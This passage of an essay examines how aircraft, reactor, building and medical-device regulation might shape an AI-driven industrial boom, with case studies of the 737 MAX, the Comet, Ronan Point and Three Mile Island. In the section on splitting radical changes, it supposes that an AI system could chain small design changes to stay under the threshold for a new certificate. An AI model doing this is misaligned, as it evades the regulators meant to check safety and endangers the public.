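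He contrasts this with industrialising Britain, where counties that spent more on poor relief had fewer riots. His argument is more about jobs than approval, but the suspended licences show how concern about jobs can affect approval. An authoritarian government can override local objections to a power line and still refuse to license robots that put millions of people out of work. If robots were profitable enough, the government could use some of the proceeds to support those people, as a democracy could.

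### Competition between American states

Binder expects companies to move to a neighboring state if one state bans robots. Companies already choose between states when they build factories. In 2020 Tesla considered Austin and Tulsa for a new car factory, chose Austin after local authorities offered tax rebates, and delivered the first cars less than two years after announcing the site. States also compete on rules. In 2025 New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity suppliers from most utility regulation, which could suit a factory with its own power plant.

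But states can't offer quicker type certificates or reactor licences, because federal agencies make those decisions. In December 2024, Texas and Utah joined the reactor developer Last Energy in suing the NRC. They argued that some small reactors pose so little danger that federal law doesn't require an NRC licence, which would leave their regulation to the states. If courts accepted this argument, states could start to compete for reactors as they do for factories. For now they compete mainly on land, taxes, building permits and power.

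### Could governments close the havens?

Governments that control essential supplies could stop a haven without persuading it to change its laws. The United States suspended exports of some aircraft technology to COMAC in May 2025, including parts for the C919's engines, and allowed them again in July. China has similar power over rare-earth magnets, which robot motors use. When it restricted exports of these magnets in April 2025, some car factories abroad had to pause production within weeks.

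In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers how a group of countries might exclude others from AI-driven growth. He thinks the United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chips, since together they produce more than half of world output. A sudden break in trade would hurt everyone, because no country makes every part of an advanced chip. He imagines output falling to a third at first, though a fast-growing economy might recover quickly.

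Davidson also explains why such a blockade might not last. American AI companies would earn far more by selling their systems to factories around the world, where most machines and workers already are. German factories could end up making robots by following instructions from American AI. Blocking this would take a large, coordinated effort, and companies would lobby against it.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates competition between two economies with advanced AI. In some simulations the follower catches up, and in others the leader's advantage keeps growing. The follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap is small. These results suggest that a strict country might find it hard to catch up if it waited for clear proof of a haven's gains before loosening its own rules.

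A blockade would work best against a small haven that needs imported chips and machines, and worst against China, which makes most of what its factories use. Even a small haven could survive an embargo by the United States or China if the other country supplied it. Closing the haven would require the two rivals to agree on an embargo, and each would gain a prosperous ally by breaking the agreement.

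## Why approval favours modified versions of old designs

A manufacturer can shorten a strict regulator's review by submitting a modified version of an approved design, because the regulator then mainly examines the changes. A new design needs a full review, often under newer and stricter rules. Companies therefore have a reason to keep modifying old designs even when a new one would be better.

### The American rule on changed aircraft

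When a company modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA first decides whether the modified aircraft needs a new type certificate. eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires one if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost everything again. FAA guidance calls such a change "substantial" and lists a different number of engines as one example.

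Smaller changes can go through as an amendment to the existing certificate. The company and the FAA then have to settle which edition of the safety rules applies. The changed-product rule, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, starts from the current edition. The parts that change, and any parts the change affects, must meet the rules in force on the date of application. A manufacturer can use older rules in three cases:

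- The FAA finds that the change is not "significant".
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- The change does affect the part, but meeting the newer rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. The FAA must also consider the change together with earlier changes to the design. Grandfathering means letting an old design, or parts of it, keep meeting the rules in force when it was first approved.

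| FAA's finding | Rules the aircraft must meet |
|---|---|
| Not significant | Older rules allowed, but none older than those in the existing certificate |
| Significant | Current rules for changed and affected parts, with exceptions; older rules for the rest |
| Substantial | Current rules for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate |

Novel features get less favourable treatment, because the FAA can impose special conditions on them even when the rest of the design is old.

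Before 2000, manufacturers could usually certify a modified aircraft under the rules applied to the original. In 2000 the FAA tightened the system with *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title explains that small changes had added up to large differences from the original products. According to FAA training material, the agency has agreed its guidance with the regulators of the European Union, Canada and Brazil, so a manufacturer would face much the same test there.

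### Fifty years of the Boeing 737

The FAA approved the first 737 in December 1967, and Boeing has never needed a new type certificate for a later version. The dates up to 2018 come from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel the US transport secretary appointed to review aircraft certification.

| Family | Approvals | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1967–1968 | |
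| Classic | 1984–1990 | Larger, quieter engines |
| Next Generation | 1997–2007 | New wing, engines and cockpit displays |
| MAX | 2017–2026 | Larger engines, new wingtips and reshaped tail |

Airbus does this too. By 2020 the certificate for its A320 family, first approved in 1988, had 43 amendments, while the certificate for Boeing's competing 737 had 13.

Boeing nearly replaced the 737 instead of producing the MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft since 2005, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on the 737. That summer, when American Airlines was about to place a large order with Airbus, Boeing decided to fit new engines after all, because this would cost less and take less time than developing a new aircraft.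 By the end of August it had commitments for 496 of the re-engined planes.

Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012 and listed 201 differences from the previous 737. In July the FAA found the change significant, though not substantial, so the changed and affected parts had to meet the 2012 rules unless Boeing could justify an exception. The MAX ended up with a mixture of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between. About 40 regulations, including one on fasteners, had exceptions, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators.

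The most important exception was for the system that warns pilots of faults. Boeing's other airliners have a central screen that shows pilots what has gone wrong and which problem to deal with first. The 737 uses an older arrangement of lights and switches, which didn't meet the current rule. In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and more pilot training, and proposed arguing that compliance was impractical. The FAA accepted the argument in 2014, according to AviationPros' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*. Boeing estimated that complying would cost more than $10 billion. MITRE, a non-profit engineering organisation that reviewed the decision for the FAA, doubted the figure because that much money could pay for a whole new aircraft (AviationPros' *As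 Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques*, 2022).

Pilot training gave Boeing another reason to keep the old cockpit. Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and a new warning system would have made that harder. The exception therefore saved both Boeing and the airlines money, and made the MAX easier to sell against a new design.

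### Repeat reactors

Companies applying to build an AP1000 could cite its certified design. The NRC also reviewed one application, eventually Vogtle's, in full as the "reference", and meant to apply the same conclusions to other AP1000 plants. The Summer plant in South Carolina applied within days of Vogtle and received its licences seven weeks after Vogtle did.

Repeating a design doesn't guarantee a quick licence. Three other AP1000 projects waited between eight and nine years because their sites raised new questions, the NRC had to deal with a design fault found during one of the reviews, and the utilities were no longer in a hurry.

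Kairos Power's test reactors in Tennessee are a more encouraging example. The NRC took about 26 months to grant a construction permit for the first, Hermes, and about 16 months for Hermes 2, a pair of similar reactors next to it. Some of the difference came from the shared location, so the comparison doesn't show how much repeating the design shortened the review.

Changing an approved reactor design is harder than copying it. Vogtle's builders needed well over 100 licence amendments during construction, many of them because details of the design had turned out to be impractical. But modifying existing reactors has added more generating capacity in recent decades than building new ones. Since the 1970s the NRC has approved more than 160 increases in the output of existing reactors, which together add about 8,000 megawatts, as much as seven or eight large new reactors would produce.

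### Standard products and one-off buildings

An architect who wants to use a product that has no evaluation report must usually pay engineers to show that it performs as well as the code requires, and their finding applies only to that building. For a client with a deadline, a product with a report is the safer choice, even if the other one is better.

In Germany, a national institute grants general approvals that let builders use a product throughout the country, usually for five years. A product without one needs "consent in the individual case" from the state government, and that consent covers one project. Designers of unusual glass structures often have to apply for this consent.

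Developers face the same choice with whole structural systems. In American earthquake zones, the standard rules don't allow towers taller than 240 feet to resist earthquakes with concrete walls alone. Engineers can go higher if they simulate the building's response to severe earthquakes and satisfy a panel of independent experts. Developers in Los Angeles and San Francisco have built many towers this way. Case-by-case approval can therefore become routine where the buildings are valuable enough, but it is a poor fit for a cheap warehouse.

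### The penalty for being first

The best measurement of this penalty comes from medicine. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Stern, compares the first high-risk medical device of each kind with later ones, using about three decades of data. These devices need FDA approval before sale. The first devices spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process, which implies a wait of roughly 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

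The novelty of the technology made little difference to the approval time, but the publication of clear FDA guidelines shortened it. This suggests that pioneers waited longer mainly because the agency hadn't yet decided what evidence to ask for, which a regulator could fix without lowering its standards. Earlier studies of new drugs had found that pioneers were approved faster, so regulation doesn't inevitably make them wait longer.

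The comparison probably misses some of the harm. The FDA publishes the devices it approves, so the approval times leave out companies that gave up or never tried to be first.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened to invention when the FDA loosened its requirements for some established types of medical device but not others. The number and quality of new technologies rose significantly in the deregulated types, especially among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. Approval costs had therefore been discouraging improvements to established types of device too.

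Aircraft offer too few cases for a similar study. The 737 MAX 8 and A320neo, both old designs with new engines, took 13 and 14 months from first flight to approval, while the completely new A350 and 787 took 17 and 20. The gap of three to seven months is close to Stern's figure, but four aircraft are weak evidence, and both modified designs were approved before the MAX crashes led the FAA to check such designs more closely. Reactors are even harder to compare. TerraPower's novel design took seven months longer to get a construction permit than the Clinch River reactor, but TVA already had an approved site for Clinch River.

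For aircraft, approval seems to be a small part of the advantage of modifying an old design. MITRE calculated that a completely new certification would add about $750 million to the cost of a derivative airliner. When Boeing chose the MAX, its finance chief estimated that a new aircraft would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and that fitting new engines would cost 10% to 15% of that. Boeing therefore stood to save something like $9 billion on development.

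AI could change those proportions. Suppose it cut the extra development cost of a new aircraft by 90%, from $9 billion to $0.9 billion, but left the extra $750 million for certification unchanged. Certification would then account for almost half of the remaining difference. AI would presumably reduce the certification cost too, but probably by less, because part of it pays for flight tests.

### Copying old machines and inventing new ones

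If growth comes from copying approved designs, as in Binder's calculation, the bias towards modifying old designs does little to slow it. Designs also improve over time as they are modified. Boeing, for example, promised that the 737 MAX would burn about 14% less fuel than its predecessor.

The bias matters much more if growth depends on radically better machines. Fast growth would also push companies even harder towards designs they could use immediately. Suppose a company must choose between a modified old machine and a new one that takes 7.2 months longer to approve. At an interest rate of 5%, the new machine has to be worth 3% more to justify the wait. In an economy growing at Binder's maximum rate of 0.79 a year, it has to be worth 61% more, because the old machine could have been multiplying in the meantime. With a gap of three years, it would have to be worth almost 11 times as much.

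A company with plenty of AI engineers might do both, building the modified machine while it waited for approval of the new one. Its competitors might still prefer to let it go first, because the first applicant pays to teach the regulator what evidence to ask for and later applicants benefit for free. In an industry with many small firms, each therefore has a reason to wait. A company large enough to use the new machine in thousands of its own factories would keep most of the benefit, so it would have less reason to wait.

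The effect would also vary across the growth loop. Makers of machine tools and factory robots can try radical ideas more freely than makers of airliners and reactors. The effect might be largest late in a boom, because the atomic-scale machines in Davidson and Hadshar's third stage have no approved predecessor to modify.

### Could AI split a radical change into small ones?

The 737's history suggests that small changes can add up to a large one. The MAX 10 can take off at about 90 tonnes, compared with 50 for the first 737. It has a different wing, engines and cockpit displays, yet it flies under an amended version of the 1967 certificate. An AI system could deliberately search for a series of changes that each stay below the threshold for a new certificate, and prepare the evidence for each one.

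Software might be the easiest part of an old aircraft design to change without needing a new certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's guidance on substantial changes focused on large structural alterations and did not count changes to software or to the crew's role. The panel also found no test for deciding when a design had become too outdated to support modern safety features, so a manufacturer could in principle amend the same certificate indefinitely.

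The FAA can already count earlier changes when it judges whether a new one is significant, and it may soon examine the accumulated changes more closely. In July 2026 an advisory group proposed comparing the finished product with a designated "reference type design" to decide whether it needs a new certificate (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report*, 2026). The group also recommended letting the public comment when the FAA excuses a manufacturer from a rule because complying would be impractical. The FAA has not adopted either proposal.

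In American flood zones, owners must bring a whole building up to current flood standards if a renovation costs at least half of the building's value. Some owners use the same tactic to stay below this limit, splitting the work into phases, so some local governments add up the cost of all work over several years.

Physical limits would stop many such plans even if the regulator didn't. Every intermediate version has to work and usually be worth selling. A company can enlarge a wing a little at a time, but there is no useful reactor halfway between one cooled by water and one cooled by sodium. Old choices also restrict later ones. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward. That changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software to compensate. A new design with longer landing gear would have avoided the problem.

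Splitting a change into smaller steps takes time too. If a radical design needs eight years for approval and AI divides it into ten one-year steps, each dependent on the one before, the series takes ten years. The company would get the final design two years later, but it could sell improved machines along the way, which might make the longer route worthwhile.

Regulators could reduce the bias by making new designs easier to approve. In June 2026 the FAA proposed updating its standards for airliners so that new and changed designs would need fewer exemptions and special conditions. Regulators could also approve a range of future changes in advance. Since 2022, American law has let medical device makers submit a plan for later modifications, and once the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without applying again. This would suit AI engineers who improve a machine every week.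 But the maker has to describe the changes beforehand and keep the device's intended use the same, so a radically different machine would still need its own approval.

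## Accidents with new hardware and the rules that followed

Getting around approval could lose more time than it saved if an accident then led to stricter rules. Governments have usually tightened the rules after serious accidents and been slow to loosen them again, a pattern known as a regulatory ratchet. But the new rules have seldom stopped a technology for long unless its buyers had an alternative.

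| Accident | Deaths | Rules that followed | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet airliner, 1954 | 56 | Fatigue test on a complete, unused cabin (1956) | Stricter standards for metal fatigue |
| Ronan Point tower, 1968 | 5 | Buildings of five or more storeys must resist progressive collapse (1970) | Extended to lower buildings in 2004 |
| Three Mile Island reactor, 1979 | 0 | New requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans | Smaller emergency zones allowed for some new reactors since 2023 |
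| SpaceShipTwo, 2014 | 1 | None on passenger safety | Congress extended its ban on such rules in 2015 |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Fuller disclosure and closer supervision (2020) | One deadline waived in 2022 |
| Starship test flights, 2023 to 2025 | 0 | Conditions on particular launches | Yearly launch limit raised from 5 to 25 in 2025 |

The Comet, Ronan Point, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX all had official approval. These cases show that officials can miss a fault in new hardware, but are only indirect evidence of what happens when a company avoids approval altogether.

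### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner, started carrying passengers in May 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to withstand much more pressure. Each flight stretched the cabin's metal and then relaxed it.

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company and its regulator both believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads. No rule required a fatigue test of the cabin. Officials drafted the first such requirements in late 1952 and 1953, when the Comet was already in service.

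De Havilland then ran a fatigue test, and the cabin section lasted at least 16,000 cycles, well beyond the planned life of 10,000. But the company had earlier tested the same section at double pressure. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, that overload had changed the metal at the corners of the squarish windows and made it more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft in service had never been overloaded this way, and their cabins could fail after about 1,000 flights.

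In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. De Havilland modified every part it suspected, but it didn't suspect the cabin, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21. (A crash near Calcutta in 1953 had killed 43, but the official inquiry blamed a storm.)

Since 1956, British rules have required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that hasn't been used for strength tests. Each new type of airliner therefore needed an extra cabin, which costs little compared with developing the airliner. The accident did far more harm to the Comet itself, which didn't return to airline service for four years. By then Boeing's 707 was ready to compete with it, and de Havilland had lost its lead. But the accident hardly slowed the spread of jets.

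### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of council flats in east London. Builders had assembled it from factory-made concrete panels, which carried the whole load without a separate frame. On 16 May 1968, about two months after residents began moving in, a gas explosion on the 18th floor blew out a load-bearing wall. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the whole corner of the building, a type of failure engineers call progressive collapse. Five people died in the accident.

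The housing minister told Parliament that the local council had certified that the block met the by-laws (Hansard, 1968), but the by-laws were inadequate. According to Apps and Brack in *The LPS files*, the National Building Agency, which advised councils on factory-made housing, received the design in 1964 but never considered progressive collapse. They also found an unpublished 1964 report by a technician at the government's building laboratory, who had inspected a similar site and warned that faulty joints could make the structure unstable. The laboratory never sent the report to the ministry.

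Ministers wanted 400,000 new homes a year and expected factories to supply many of them. On the day of the collapse, the housing minister wrote to the prime minister, worried that the government had "pushed" the design on councils (BBC's *Ronan Point*). Ronan Point is the closest of these cases to an industrial boom because the officials responsible for safety worked for a government that wanted to build quickly.

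According to Hansard (1970), the new building regulations came into force in April 1970, less than two years after the collapse. Some engineers thought them excessive. The Institution of Structural Engineers complained in *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969) that officials had taken the evidence about gas explosions too literally. But the main changes still applied 50 years after the collapse, according to The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* (2018).

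Existing towers also needed strengthening. By November 1968 councils in London planned to move 6,000 people out of 29 blocks while builders did the work (Building's *Council evacuates 1430 families, or 6000 people, to fortify 29 blocks* (1968)). Across the country, inspecting and strengthening tall blocks cost about £18 million, or £44 million at 1978 prices (Hansard (1979)). Enforcement was less strict than the rules. As far as officials could later establish, the ministry never asked councils to report what they had done to each block (Hansard (1984)).

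Factory-made systems fell from 42% of council housebuilding in 1969 to 5% in 1977. The accident was only one cause, since interest rates were rising, public money was short and councils were turning away from towers. The inquiry had found no reason to stop using concrete panels, but councils went back to other methods of construction because they could do so easily.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had been operating commercially for three months when a valve stuck open on 28 March 1979. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Nobody died, and little radiation escaped.

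A presidential commission found that regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small failures and to the people running the plant. A valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor in 1977, and its operators had made the same mistake, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The NRC responded with new requirements for training, instruments, control rooms and emergency planning, many of which applied to reactors that were already half-built.

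Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared reactors under construction at the time of the accident with those finished before it. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke reports that the later group cost 2.8 times as much and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures exclude interest, so the high interest rates of the period can't directly explain the increase.

But costs were already rising before the accident, so the comparison probably overstates its effect. The number of regulatory guides for reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A 1971 court decision had also imposed new environmental rules on 88 reactors. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

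Utilities had other reasons to stop building. Koomey points out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%. Utilities usually aimed for 15% to 20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but from 1975 they had at least 30% more. The last order for a reactor came in 1978, and utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Construction times did rise sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and 1974, which would have been well advanced when the new rules arrived. Koomey considers this suggestive but not conclusive, since a utility with too much capacity might also build slowly deliberately.

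*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. In 1988, government analysts linked these costs to the many new safety rules, but also to poor planning, constant redesign and low morale. None of these studies isolates the effect of the accident, which clearly made half-built reactors more expensive but probably didn't cause the collapse in new orders.

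Other countries' experience is disputed too. Lovering and her co-authors report that the cost of South Korean reactors fell by about half between those begun in 1972 and those begun in 1997, despite Three Mile Island and the much worse Chernobyl accident of 1986. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse them of selecting data and wrongly leaving out interest. If the Korean figures are roughly right, a country can keep building cheaply after an accident elsewhere.

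### The 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified as a derivative of the older 737. MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. A congressional inquiry and a panel of international regulators both found that the FAA had not fully understood the final version.

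A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, 17 months after the first MAX entered service, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the flight-control software activated by mistake, but let the aircraft keep flying. It estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

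Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. It also gives the agency more control over the company engineers who check designs on its behalf, and penalises managers who pressure them.

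Closer checking also slowed the approval of later versions. The MAX 10 took about five times as long as the MAX 8 to get from first flight to approval, though closer checking was only part of the reason. But Congress loosened one part of the law before it took full effect. The law barred the FAA, after December 2022, from approving any airliner that lacked a modern system for alerting pilots. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them and instead required Boeing to make two smaller safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

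### Accidents that changed little

SpaceX's first full Starship launch, in April 2023, wrecked its launch pad and threw concrete across the surrounding land. The FAA required 63 corrective actions, and Starship flew again seven months later. In January 2025 another Starship broke up and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course. The next one flew seven weeks later, before the investigation had finished, and it broke up too. That May the FAA enlarged the area it closed to aircraft during launches but also allowed 25 launches a year from the Texas site instead of five.

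A fatal accident doesn't always lead to new rules. SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built to carry tourists, broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing one of its two pilots. The next year Congress extended its ban on most rules for the safety of people aboard spacecraft.

The Titan submersible is a clearer case of a company that bypassed approval. Its owner, OceanGate, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* without ever having an independent body certify the carbon-fibre hull. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. In 2025 the US Coast Guard's inquiry recommended closing the gaps in the rules that OceanGate had used. The FDA had also moved to close a gap after briefly allowing Covid antibody tests to be sold without its review. In both cases, the change threatened only one product or a small industry.

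Regulators also loosen rules when they have evidence that a danger has passed, but doing so can take decades. From 1953, American rules kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, because piston engines often failed. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began letting some twin-engine jets fly up to two hours from an airport, and it later let them fly much farther. The standard ten-mile emergency zone around American reactors dates from 1980, after Three Mile Island, and the NRC approved a general rule allowing smaller zones for new kinds of reactor only in 2023.

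The faster licensing of 2025 and 2026 is further evidence that regulation doesn't only tighten, although it changes procedures more than safety standards. Nuclear power has also regained political support outside the United States, as Nathrath describes in *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*. But if rules took 40 years to correct, a boom that doubled output every year would end long before the correction was complete.

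### Deaths, dread and substitutes

How much an accident changes an industry depends little on the number of deaths and more on whether the people in danger chose the risk. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet it changed an industry more than the death of a test pilot did. Test pilots chose the risk, while airline passengers, tenants and a reactor's neighbours relied on someone else to check the hardware.

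How much people dread a technology also matters. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people especially fear risks that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and that nuclear power ranked very high among these. Few people expect a rocket exploding over the sea to hurt them, however spectacular it looks.

After the rules change, a technology's future depends partly on whether its buyers have substitutes. Councils could stop building with panels, and utilities could burn coal. Airlines that wanted a MAX had few alternatives, because Airbus had already sold years of production, so most waited. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* supports this explanation. It finds that reactor construction slowed after Chernobyl mainly in democracies, and more in those with large fossil fuel reserves. The paper interprets this as a sign of political influence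 by energy companies, but it also fits the simpler idea that countries with plenty of coal could more easily do without reactors. The slowdown also kept older, less safe reactors running longer, so caution about new hardware can itself be dangerous.

Most of these few cases are famous because they had large consequences, while thousands of other industrial accidents lead only to a repair and perhaps a fine. The pattern is therefore tentative, but it suggests that an accident in a remote robot factory would do little to slow an industrial boom. No neighbours would be at risk, and a government that depended on the robots would want them repaired instead of banned. An accident at a reactor or chemical plant near a city could bring much stricter rules, as could a robot that killed people in their homes.

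### A hidden fault in a growing fleet

Fast growth makes a late discovery worse. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 robots of a new design, all with a fault that appears only after three years of use. If the fleet doubles every year, then after $\tau$ years it contains

$$N = 1{,}000 \times 2^{\tau}$$

robots. There are 8,000 by the time the first ones fail, and every one has the fault. The table compares this fleet with one that grows by a steady 1,000 robots a year.

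| Years before the fault appears | Fleet that doubles every year | Fleet that adds 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 | About 1 million | 11,000 |

The ten-year case is realistic for buildings. British builders had used large panels in tall blocks for ten years when Ronan Point fell in 1968, and by then there were about 30,000 flats in tall system-built blocks. By contrast, de Havilland had built only twelve original Comets, according to This Day in Aviation. If the Comet fleet had doubled every few months, many more people might have died before anyone understood the fault.

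One advantage of a fast-growing fleet is that most of it is young. When the first 1,000 robots in a fleet of 8,000 reach three years old, only 1,000 more will reach that age in the following year, 2,000 in the year after and 4,000 in the third. If engineers find a repair quickly, they can fix most of the fleet before it fails.

Growth also helps reveal faults that occur at random rather than through wear. If such a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 robot-years, a fleet that starts at 1,000 robots and doubles every year should have its first failure after about three years, compared with about ten for a fleet that stays at 1,000.

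Testing the robots for three years first leaves a company with more of them only if the fault would otherwise halt its work for longer than three years. Suppose two companies each start with 1,000 robots and can double that number every year. The first expands at once and has 8,000 after three years, but then has to stop everything while it fixes the fault. The second spends those three years testing, finds the fault, and starts expanding with 1,000 sound robots. If the halt lasts 20 months, like the American grounding of the MAX, the first company still has 8,000 robots when it ends, and the second has about 3,200. If the halt lasts four years, like the Comet's absence from airline service, the second has 16,000.

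So if only growth matters, skipping approval backfires only when an accident stops production for longer than approval would have taken. Most accidents in this section didn't stop production for that long, and some new designs have no serious fault. The calculation leaves out the people a fault might kill, and protecting them is the main reason for testing. It also leaves out anything the first company's robots produced during the three years, which makes starting at once more tempting.

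Lasting rules could do more economic damage than the halt. If an accident led a government to add a one-year wait to all new capital, Binder's maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.49, by the fixed-delay equation. After about four and a half years, the economy would be smaller than if all growth had stopped for 20 months and then resumed at the old rate. A rule this broad seems unlikely, though. The Comet rule, for example, added only one test for each new type of aircraft.

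### Finding faults sooner

People who expect fast growth can reply that better technology would reveal faults much earlier. AI engineers could simulate many more failures than human engineers can, and sensors could detect the first cracks. If engineers found the robots' fault in three months instead of three years, the fleet would have grown by only 19% by then. Robots could also repair other robots, and the number available for repairs would grow with the fleet.

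Simulation would probably have helped with the Comet. De Havilland calculated only an average stress near the window corners, and modern software would easily find the much higher peak. The problem at Ronan Point was that most engineers hadn't considered what would happen if a wall disappeared. An AI system could check this routinely by removing each part of a design in turn. But a simulation can leave out something important, just as de Havilland's fatigue test did.

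Someone also has to act on what tests and sensors show. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this result. The Titan's hull carried sensors meant to warn of damage, and their readings changed after a loud bang on a dive in 2022. OceanGate kept diving, and the hull imploded the next year. Companies racing to grow would have strong reasons to explain away such warnings.

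Some defects are also faster to fix than others. A company can send new software to a million robots overnight, but strengthening a million buildings would take physical work on each one. Even so, the MAX, whose main fix was software, stayed grounded for 20 months while Boeing and regulators checked the changes and reviewed pilot training.

American aviation rules let a manufacturer get a type certificate before its full fatigue test is complete, but no aircraft may fly more than half as many cycles as the test airframe has survived. Production can therefore begin before testing ends, while the test stays ahead of the fleet. If a test robot aged four times as fast as those in service, a fault that takes three years of normal use to develop would appear after nine months, when the fleet had grown to about 1,700 robots rather than the 8,000 it would reach by year three. Faster testing works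 for faults caused by repeated use, but corrosion and other slow chemical changes are harder to speed up reliably, so some faults would still take years to appear.
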